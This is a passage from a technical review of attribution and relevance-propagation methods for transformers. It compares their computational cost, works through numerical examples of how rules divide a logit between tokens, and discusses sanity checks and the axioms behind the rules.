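*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* reports how many arithmetic operations each method needs to produce one map on a standard vision transformer. The last column gives each method's faithfulness score, measured by inserting and deleting pixels, with missing pixels filled in with the average colour. Higher scores are better.

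| Method | Billions of operations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 67 | 0.29 |
| GradSkip | 69 | 0.45 |
| Relevance-weighted attention maps | 378 | 0.29 |
| TIS | 17,809 | 0.42 |
| RISE | 140,927 | 0.30 |

TIS and RISE both run the model on many partly hidden copies of the image. RISE took about 2,100 times as much arithmetic as AttnLRP and scored nearly the same, while TIS scored clearly better than both. GradSkip's developers ran this comparison, so the ranking is less dependable than the operation counts. The counts leave out memory and the time spent moving data, which often limits speed on a GPU.

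### Toolkits and new architectures

The same calculation can run at different speeds in different software. LXT, the toolkit from AttnLRP's developers, originally replaced the backward step of every layer with an explicit relevance rule. Arras and colleagues extended the modified Gradient × Input approach to AttnLRP, so that PyTorch's ordinary gradient code does most of the computation. They compared their version with LXT as of February 2025 on 1,000 sentences. Theirs was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, depending on the GPU.

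LXT has changed since then. Its developers now describe the explicit version as slow and list it separately from their quickstart example, so new users probably won't see the measured advantage. They release the code under the permissive BSD-3 licence but warn that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use. A company would need to resolve the patent issue before building LRP into a product.

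Programming effort depends on how much of a method has to be written by hand. ALTI-Logit takes two forward passes, and the second needs custom code that uses attention matrices and weights from inside each layer. The method was written for pre-norm language models such as GPT-2. To run it on Llama, Arras and colleagues had to add support for RMSNorm and for grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. They decided against adapting it to BERT because post-norm layers and BERT's fill-in-the-blank predictions would have required a substantial redesign.

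With modified Gradient × Input, the gradient software already handles linear layers, residual additions and shared keys, so the programmer has to change only the nonlinear steps, such as normalisation, activation functions and products of two signals. If the programmer forgets one of these steps, the code gives no error message but produces a plausible map with the wrong scores. Gated MLP blocks and the routers in mixture-of-experts models are easy to miss, although the rules for them made a large difference on Mixtral.

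Some recent models replace many of their attention layers. Qwen3.5-9B combines ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a fixed-size memory and update it at every token. These layers have no attention matrix for rollout to multiply. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives backward rules for them that cover values, keys, queries and two gates, one for how much of the old memory to keep and one for how strongly to write the new value.

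### Explaining thousands of generated tokens

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each token is a separate prediction. Explaining M tokens one at a time takes M times as much compute as explaining one. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that integrated gradients can take over 10 hours for a 5,000-token response, or about 7 seconds per token.

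Their method, FlashTrace, explains a whole span of tokens at once. It uses the same closeness scores as Information Flow Routes, but first adds up the vectors at all positions in the span. Source token j contributes αᵢⱼvⱼ to position i, where vⱼ is its transformed value vector, and vⱼ is the same for every i. So

Σᵢ αᵢⱼ vⱼ = vⱼ × Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

and the expensive transformation happens once per source token instead of once per pair. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times over existing methods.

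However, adding the vectors first can hide a token's influence. If a token contributes (1, 0) at one position and (−1, 0) at another, its total and its score are both zero, even though it affected both predictions.

Long reasoning also makes the explanation less useful. Pan and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain the final answers of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a retrieval task. The model's reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. With reasoning, the share of key input tokens that ranked in the top 10% of the input by attribution fell from 26% to below 10%. The answer does depend on the reasoning just before it, so this isn't exactly an error, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know which part of the prompt mattered.

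FlashTrace therefore runs again, this time explaining the reasoning tokens in proportion to the scores they received. Each round takes about as much computation as one forward pass. VTRACE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, computes its token-to-token scores once and reuses them, so explaining more of the response adds little time. The median time was 0.24 seconds to explain one span and 0.26 seconds to explain all the generated tokens. At around 3,000 tokens, VTRACE used 31 GB of memory, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP.

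DeltaTrace avoids the repeated rounds by explaining a single number, the response's total log-probability. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-sequence marker. One backward pass then divides the difference between the two totals among the replaced tokens. The response tokens are the same in both runs, so they receive none of the attribution.

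At each step, DeltaTrace uses the slope between the two runs, which is the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. For a product such as attention weight times value, it averages over the two possible orders of change, as AttnLRP does. In the two-token example, using zero vectors as the replacement makes the two attention weights equal. Token 1 then scores −1.69 and token 2 scores 6.44, which add up to the full 4.75, whereas AttnLRP left 0.60 unassigned. But removing the tokens one at a time has effects of −2.75 and 3.75, so scores that add up exactly can still be inaccurate for single tokens.

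Liang and colleagues process attention in tiles and recompute one layer at a time, so the extra memory grows in proportion to the text's length, though the arithmetic in ordinary attention layers still grows with the square of that length. On 16 examples with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds for a single round. Their peak memory was 18.8 GB and 21.5 GB respectively, including about 16 GB in each case for the model's weights at two bytes per parameter. Yuan and colleagues measured 87 GB for AttnLRP in a different test, but the contrast suggests that a backward pass on a model of this size can use much less memory than that.

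DeltaTrace's speed does not seem to make it less faithful. When Liang and colleagues removed prompt tokens in order of their scores, DeltaTrace had the best result on 10 of 13 tasks. On maths problems, its area under the curve (lower is better) was 0.23, compared with 0.35 for FlashTrace and 0.37 for AttnLRP. On an eight-item retrieval task, it did worse than both, with 0.43 against 0.35 and 0.38. The test also suits DeltaTrace, because it replaces removed tokens with the same end-of-sequence marker that DeltaTrace uses as its reference.

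### Predicting the scores instead of computing them

Another way to save time is to do most of the computation in advance. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, trained a small estimator to predict how much hiding a region of an image would lower the probability of the model's words. For each region and each stretch of reasoning, the estimator multiplies the average attention weight in every head by a learned number for that head. They trained it on the results of hiding 32 random combinations of regions for each of 2,000 examples.

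Training vStream took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. It then needed 0.024 seconds per ten generated tokens on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, compared with 2.60 seconds for AttnLRP. The time saved exceeds the training time after about 63,000 generated tokens, which might be a few dozen long answers. Because the scoring runs in the background, a user can see which regions the model is using as it generates an answer.

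On the same model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72 for vStream, 0.71 for AttnLRP and 0.40 for attention averaged over all heads. Since vStream's only inputs at this stage are attention weights, the weights evidently contain much more information about causal effects than a plain average shows, but learning to extract it takes thousands of experiments on the model. Random scores reached a correlation of 0.31, which is puzzling because one would expect roughly zero.

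Kang and colleagues found that the estimator works less well on kinds of task it wasn't trained on. When they trained it on one category, such as maths or documents, the correlation was 0.70 to 0.74 on that category but 0.53 to 0.65 on the others. Training on a mixture of all five categories removed most of this weakness. Because the learned numbers belong to particular heads, a model with different heads would need its own estimator.

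## What does a relevance score mean, and what can it not show?

With the attention weights frozen, at least three methods can divide the two-token example's logit of 4.75 between the tokens. The slope rule gives −1.5 to token 1 and 6.25 to token 2, Shapley values give 0 and 4.75, and DePass's softmax gives about 1.54 and 3.21. Each pair adds up to 4.75, but token 1 counts against the prediction under the slope rule, makes no difference under Shapley values and counts towards the prediction under DePass.

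To get the Shapley values, we add the tokens to an empty input in both possible orders and average each token's effect on the logit, which starts at 0. If token 1 comes first, it raises the logit to 1.5 and the neuron stays off, and token 2 then adds 3.25. If token 2 comes first, it raises the logit to 6.25, and token 1 then lowers it by 1.5. Token 1's average is (1.5 − 1.5)/2, or 0, and token 2's is (3.25 + 6.25)/2, or 4.75.

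DePass, Hong and colleagues' method, does not change the direct contributions of 1.5 and 1.25. Its softmax splits the neuron's contribution of 2 into 0.04 for token 1 and 1.96 for token 2.

These rules disagree about one quantity, the joint effect of the two tokens. Token 1 alone would produce a logit of 1.5 and token 2 alone would produce 6.25, for a total of 7.75, but together they produce 4.75. The joint effect is the difference of −3, which arises because token 1 suppresses a neuron that token 2 activates.

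| Rule | Token 1's score | Token 2's score | Joint effect in token 1's score | Joint effect in token 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope rule | −1.50 | 6.25 | −3.00 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0 | 4.75 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| DePass | 1.54 | 3.21 | 0.04 | −3.04 |

Conservation requires only that the two shares of the joint effect add up to −3, so it doesn't determine which rule is right. Stronger requirements don't settle this either. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy one set of four axioms, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses other sets to single out integrated gradients. Choosing between these axioms therefore means choosing how to divide joint effects. On the frozen example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives −1.5 and 6.25, because the neuron stays on along the whole straight path from zero.

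### Contribution and causal effect

Removing a token removes both its own effect and the whole joint effect, so removing token 2 lowers the logit by only 3.25, not by its slope-rule score of 6.25. Measured by removal, the two tokens' effects are −1.5 and 3.25. These add up to 1.75 because they count the joint effect twice, so no scores that add up to 4.75 can match both.

The ReLU causes the mismatch. Suppose we gradually shrink token 2's part of the stream. The logit first falls at the rate given by the slope rule, so removing 40% of that part lowers the logit by 40% of 6.25, or 2.5. The pre-activation then reaches zero and the neuron switches off. Removing the other 60% lowers the logit by only its direct contribution, 0.75. A slope-rule score is therefore accurate for changes that leave every neuron on the same side of its threshold.

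Similar overestimates occur in trained models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient-based estimates for the connections in a model with the measured effects of patching them. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were, on average, about twice as large. The paper also changed the value of one extreme connection gradually from the original to the replacement, and the effect levelled off partway, as it does for token 2.

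A high score also doesn't show that a component matters for a particular task. Chen and colleagues compared indirect-object prompts, where one of two names appears twice, with matched control prompts containing three different names, which leave the circuit no repeated name to detect. They found that UNPACK gives high credit to components in layer 0, the first layer of GPT-2 small, on every prompt.

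They traced credit backward from the S-inhibition heads, which steer the model away from the repeated name. A duplicate-token head in layer 3 received 4.4% of the credit on the original prompts and 0.2% on the controls. The share for an induction head in layer 5 fell from 3.0% to 0.25%. But the five strongest layer-0 heads received 53% on the original prompts and 58% on the controls.

Without the control, one would probably conclude that the layer-0 heads are mainly responsible for detecting the repetition. Two of the five do belong to the circuit according to patching experiments, but their relevance scores aren't evidence of this, because they stay high when the task is removed. Chen and colleagues compare layer 0 to a bias term, which contributes to every prediction regardless of the input. Such a component can still be necessary for everything the model does, even if it doesn't help distinguish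 one prompt from another. In their removal tests on Pythia models, cutting early layers off from later MLP blocks did the most damage. Some tasks also have no suitable control, and Chen and colleagues had none for comparing years.

The comparison can be built into the score. An LRP score multiplies a component's output by a weight from the backward pass, so it implicitly compares the component with an output of zero. Jafari and colleagues apply such weights to the difference between a component's outputs on two prompts, so a component that does the same thing on both prompts gets a score of zero. The close agreement between their scores and activation patching is therefore good evidence for the weights, but it doesn't show that ordinary relevance scores measure causal effects.

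Scores that add up correctly also don't show how a small change to the input would affect the output. Suppose a model has one input, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. A conserving method must give that input a score of 1, whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general limit on methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the whole change in the model's output from the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. The paper shows that, for moderately flexible models, we can't conclude that users of these scores beat random guessing at predicting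 the model's behaviour on changed inputs without further assumptions about the data or the training. A plain gradient does show the effect of small changes but, as Arras and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain the logit itself.

### Are the rules arbitrary?

Chen and colleagues call LRP's rules heuristic and object that different rules give different scores, so no one can say what a score means or which rule is better. LRP's defenders usually reply with deep Taylor decomposition, a derivation presented in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). It approximates each layer by a straight line from a reference point, called the root point. An input's score is the slope at the root point multiplied by the input's distance from it.

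The example's neuron shows how much relevance scores depend on the root point. At the actual input, (1.5, 1.25), the neuron's contribution to the logit has a slope of −2 for the stream's first entry, which comes from token 1, and 4 for the second entry, which comes from token 2. The contribution reaches zero wherever the first entry is twice the second, and any point on that line can serve as the root if we use the slopes on the side where the neuron is on.

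| Root point | Token 1's share | Token 2's share |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −3 | 5 |
| (1.5, 0.75) | 0 | 2 |
| (1.7, 0.85), the nearest root | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| (2.5, 1.25) | 2 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 2, the neuron's contribution, and moving the root along the line can produce any other split of that total. Putting the root at the origin gives the same result as the slope rule.

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) proves a stronger version of this for whole ReLU networks. The method reduces to a form of Gradient × Input if the root points stay constant when a layer's input changes slightly, but if they vary with the input, it can be used to justify any explanation. The paper also finds that the usual rules often imply root points where the network's slopes differ from those at the actual input, so Taylor's theorem gives no guarantee there.

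Achtibat and colleagues derive AttnLRP's rules in this framework, and they too have to pick reference points. They expand the softmax at its actual input but the normalisation at zero, because expanding the normalisation at its actual input would leave almost no relevance for the tokens. This choice is reasonable because the alternative gives a useless map, but the derivation only makes the assumptions behind a rule clear and doesn't show that they are right.

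AttnLRP's equal split of a product's relevance between its factors has better support, since it follows from Shapley values with a zero baseline. But this justifies only a single step, because using Shapley values at each step doesn't generally give the Shapley values of the whole network.

### The same function with different scores

Suppose a model multiplies 2, 2 and 3 to get 12. If it does this in one step, AttnLRP's rule gives each factor a third of the relevance, or 4. If it multiplies 2 by 2 first and then the result by 3, the rule gives half to the 3 and half to the product of the 2s, so the scores are 3, 3 and 6. Shapley values and integrated gradients, both with a zero baseline, give 4, 4 and 4 in either case.

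*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which proposed integrated gradients, requires an attribution method to avoid this kind of difference. Under this requirement, called implementation invariance, scores must depend only on the function from inputs to outputs. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations*, SHAP also satisfies it, while LRP and DeepLIFT don't.

LRP can give the same scores to two networks that compute the same function. If both are ReLU networks without biases, the slope rule equals Gradient × Input, and a gradient depends only on the function. The scores differ when a rule drops negative terms, treats some steps as constant or splits a product's relevance among its factors. Methods for transformers do at least one of these.

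I don't think the objection matters much for scores of heads and neurons. Two networks can give identical outputs through different heads, and a score that describes the heads has to differ between them. The objection is more serious for token scores. The order of two multiplications has no bearing on which word mattered, but changing it changed the scores from 4, 4, 4 to 3, 3, 6. Llama's gated neurons add an extra product to every layer, so comparing its token scores with GPT-2's may partly measure the difference in architecture.

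### Backward rules that ignore the later layers

In 2018, Adebayo and others proposed a sanity check for attribution maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and tested whether the map changed. Randomizing the weights makes the network's predictions meaningless, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining them.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that many backward rules fail this check on image classifiers. They also left the network intact and compared the maps for the correct class with those for a random class. The failing rules produced almost identical maps for the two classes, with a structural similarity close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

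This happens because a rule that keeps only positive terms passes relevance back through matrices without negative entries, and the result of multiplying many such matrices barely depends on where the relevance started. For example, in a network with two neurons per layer, A and B, neuron A might pass 60% of its relevance to the A below it and 40% to the B below it, while neuron B passes 30% to A and 70% to B. The A neuron three layers down then receives 44% of the relevance if it all starts on A, and 42% if it all starts on B. After ten layers, the two cases differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Rollout's drift toward the first token comes from the same kind of matrix product.

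Negative shares prevent this. If A passed on 160% and −60%, and B passed on −50% and 150%, the difference between the two cases would roughly double with each layer. It matters, then, which rules a method uses:

- The problem affects LRP rules that keep only positive terms, deep Taylor decomposition, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients. A common LRP rule that counts positive terms twice as heavily as negative ones also fails.
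- The proportional rule and DeepLIFT passed. LRP with frozen attention weights and AttnLRP both use the proportional rule on language models, with a small stabilising constant.
- The gamma rule lies between the two groups, since it becomes a positive-only rule as γ grows. Sixt and colleagues did not test it.

The version of LRP that Voita, Sennrich and Titov used for translation transformers counts only positive terms. The LRP pass in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* also counts only positive terms, but the method then multiplies the result by gradients, which do depend on later layers. Sixt and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. One of them, ResNet-50, has residual connections and showed the same pattern, but how far relevance converges in a transformer has yet to be measured.

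Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, answered that the check is flawed. Five of the six authors helped invent LRP. They proved that a map of pure noise gets an almost perfect result, because two noise maps have nothing in common. They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, randomising the layers above can't make that patch relevant. In a network with residual connections, randomising one block may leave most of the signal intact. They found that the class scores of a ResNet-34 before and after such a change were still clearly correlated.

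These are good reasons not to rank methods by this check, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites them to explain why it leaves out the structural similarity measure. But they explain only why two maps should share some features, not why the positive-only rules gave nearly the same map for two different classes in an unaltered network. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests reading such maps as pictures of the input information the network used instead of scores for the inputs.

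Recent results also depend on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the parameters of a vision transformer. A gradient-weighted version of rollout barely changed by cosine similarity, but its ranking of the image patches deteriorated. Another map in the study kept a cosine similarity of 0.963, but its top 10% of patches overlapped with the original's by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values score high on cosine similarity even when they highlight different places. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), even the ranking barely changed. The study tested a variant called SplitLRP on an image classifier, and after it randomised the last three fully connected layers, the rank correlation with the original map was still about 1.00.

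### What freezing and biases leave out

A map can't show what caused the quantities it freezes. In the hat example, the attention weights were frozen, so the second "Ben" got no credit for directing the head to "blue".

Relevance scores can also miss a token's effect through normalisation. Suppose token A contributes (3, 0) to a final vector, token B contributes (0, 4), and the readout vector is (1, 0). RMSNorm divides the sum by 3.54, so the logit is 0.85. If the divisor is frozen, A is assigned the whole logit and B is assigned zero. But without B, the divisor would be 2.12 and the logit would be 1.41, so B lowers the logit by making the vector longer.

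Treating the attention weights and normalisation divisors as fixed is defensible when the goal is to explain what the model added up, given those values. AttnLRP and UNPACK also assign some credit to the queries and keys, but in fixed proportions, so the amounts reflect the choice of proportions as much as they measure the model's computation. Neither method sends credit through the normalisation divisor.

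Biases raise a different problem because they receive relevance that is then not assigned to any token. When the neuron in the example has a bias of 1, the logit is 6.75. The tokens score −1.5 and 6.25, and the bias receives the remaining 2. In this case the 2 has a clear meaning, since it is the logit the model would produce with neither token present. Achtibat and colleagues mention that such amounts could instead be spread equally over the inputs. The scores would then be −0.5 and 7.25, which add up to 6.75 but include an amount that doesn't depend on the tokens.

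It seems better to leave the bias's share unassigned, as long as the map reports its size. Without that figure, a reader may assume the token scores add up to the whole logit. In the original example, AttnLRP's token scores add up to 4.15 instead of 4.75, because the constant part of the softmax absorbs 0.60.

### The case for simple attention maps

An attention weight doesn't depend on a choice of root point, baseline, target word or rule for joint effects, so two people who look at the same head on the same text will get the same map. The weight also describes something the model does, though only one step of its computation. If a head gives token 1 a weight of 0.75, its output contains exactly 0.75 times token 1's transformed value vector.

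The attention map is also easy to read. It has a row for every position and a column for every token, so a head that always attends to the previous word appears as a line beside the diagonal. A relevance map for one prediction has only one score per token, so it can't show this pattern. Arras and colleagues, who prefer decomposition methods, grant that maps built from attention weights are intuitively appealing.

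These advantages apply only to a single head. A map of the whole model requires decisions about how to combine heads and layers, and rollout's assumptions are no better founded than LRP's. An attention weight also loses its exact meaning when it is read as credit. Chen and colleagues tested this reading with a version of UNPACK that splits a head's credit among positions according to attention weight alone. The start-of-text marker then got the highest score on 32% of indirect-object prompts and 18% of factual prompts. It never got the highest score when they split the credit according to what each position added to the output.

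### Which question each map answers

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, traces many of their failures to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as the baseline. It also argues that a method fails when people ask it a question it was not designed to answer, for instance a causal one. The methods for transformers answer quite different questions:

| Question | What answers it |
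|---|---|
| Which positions does this head take values from? | The head's attention weights |
| How would tokens mix if all heads counted equally and half of every vector stayed in place? | Rollout |
| How much of a position's new vector came from each token's vector in this layer? | Vector lengths or ALTI's scores |
| Which tokens support or oppose this output, given the attention weights and neuron slopes the model used? | DecompX, or LRP with frozen attention weights |
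| Which tokens helped direct the attention? | AttnLRP or UNPACK, in proportions fixed by their rules |
| Which components respond to this task in particular? | Component scores compared with a matched control prompt |
| What would the model do without this token or component? | Running the model again without it |
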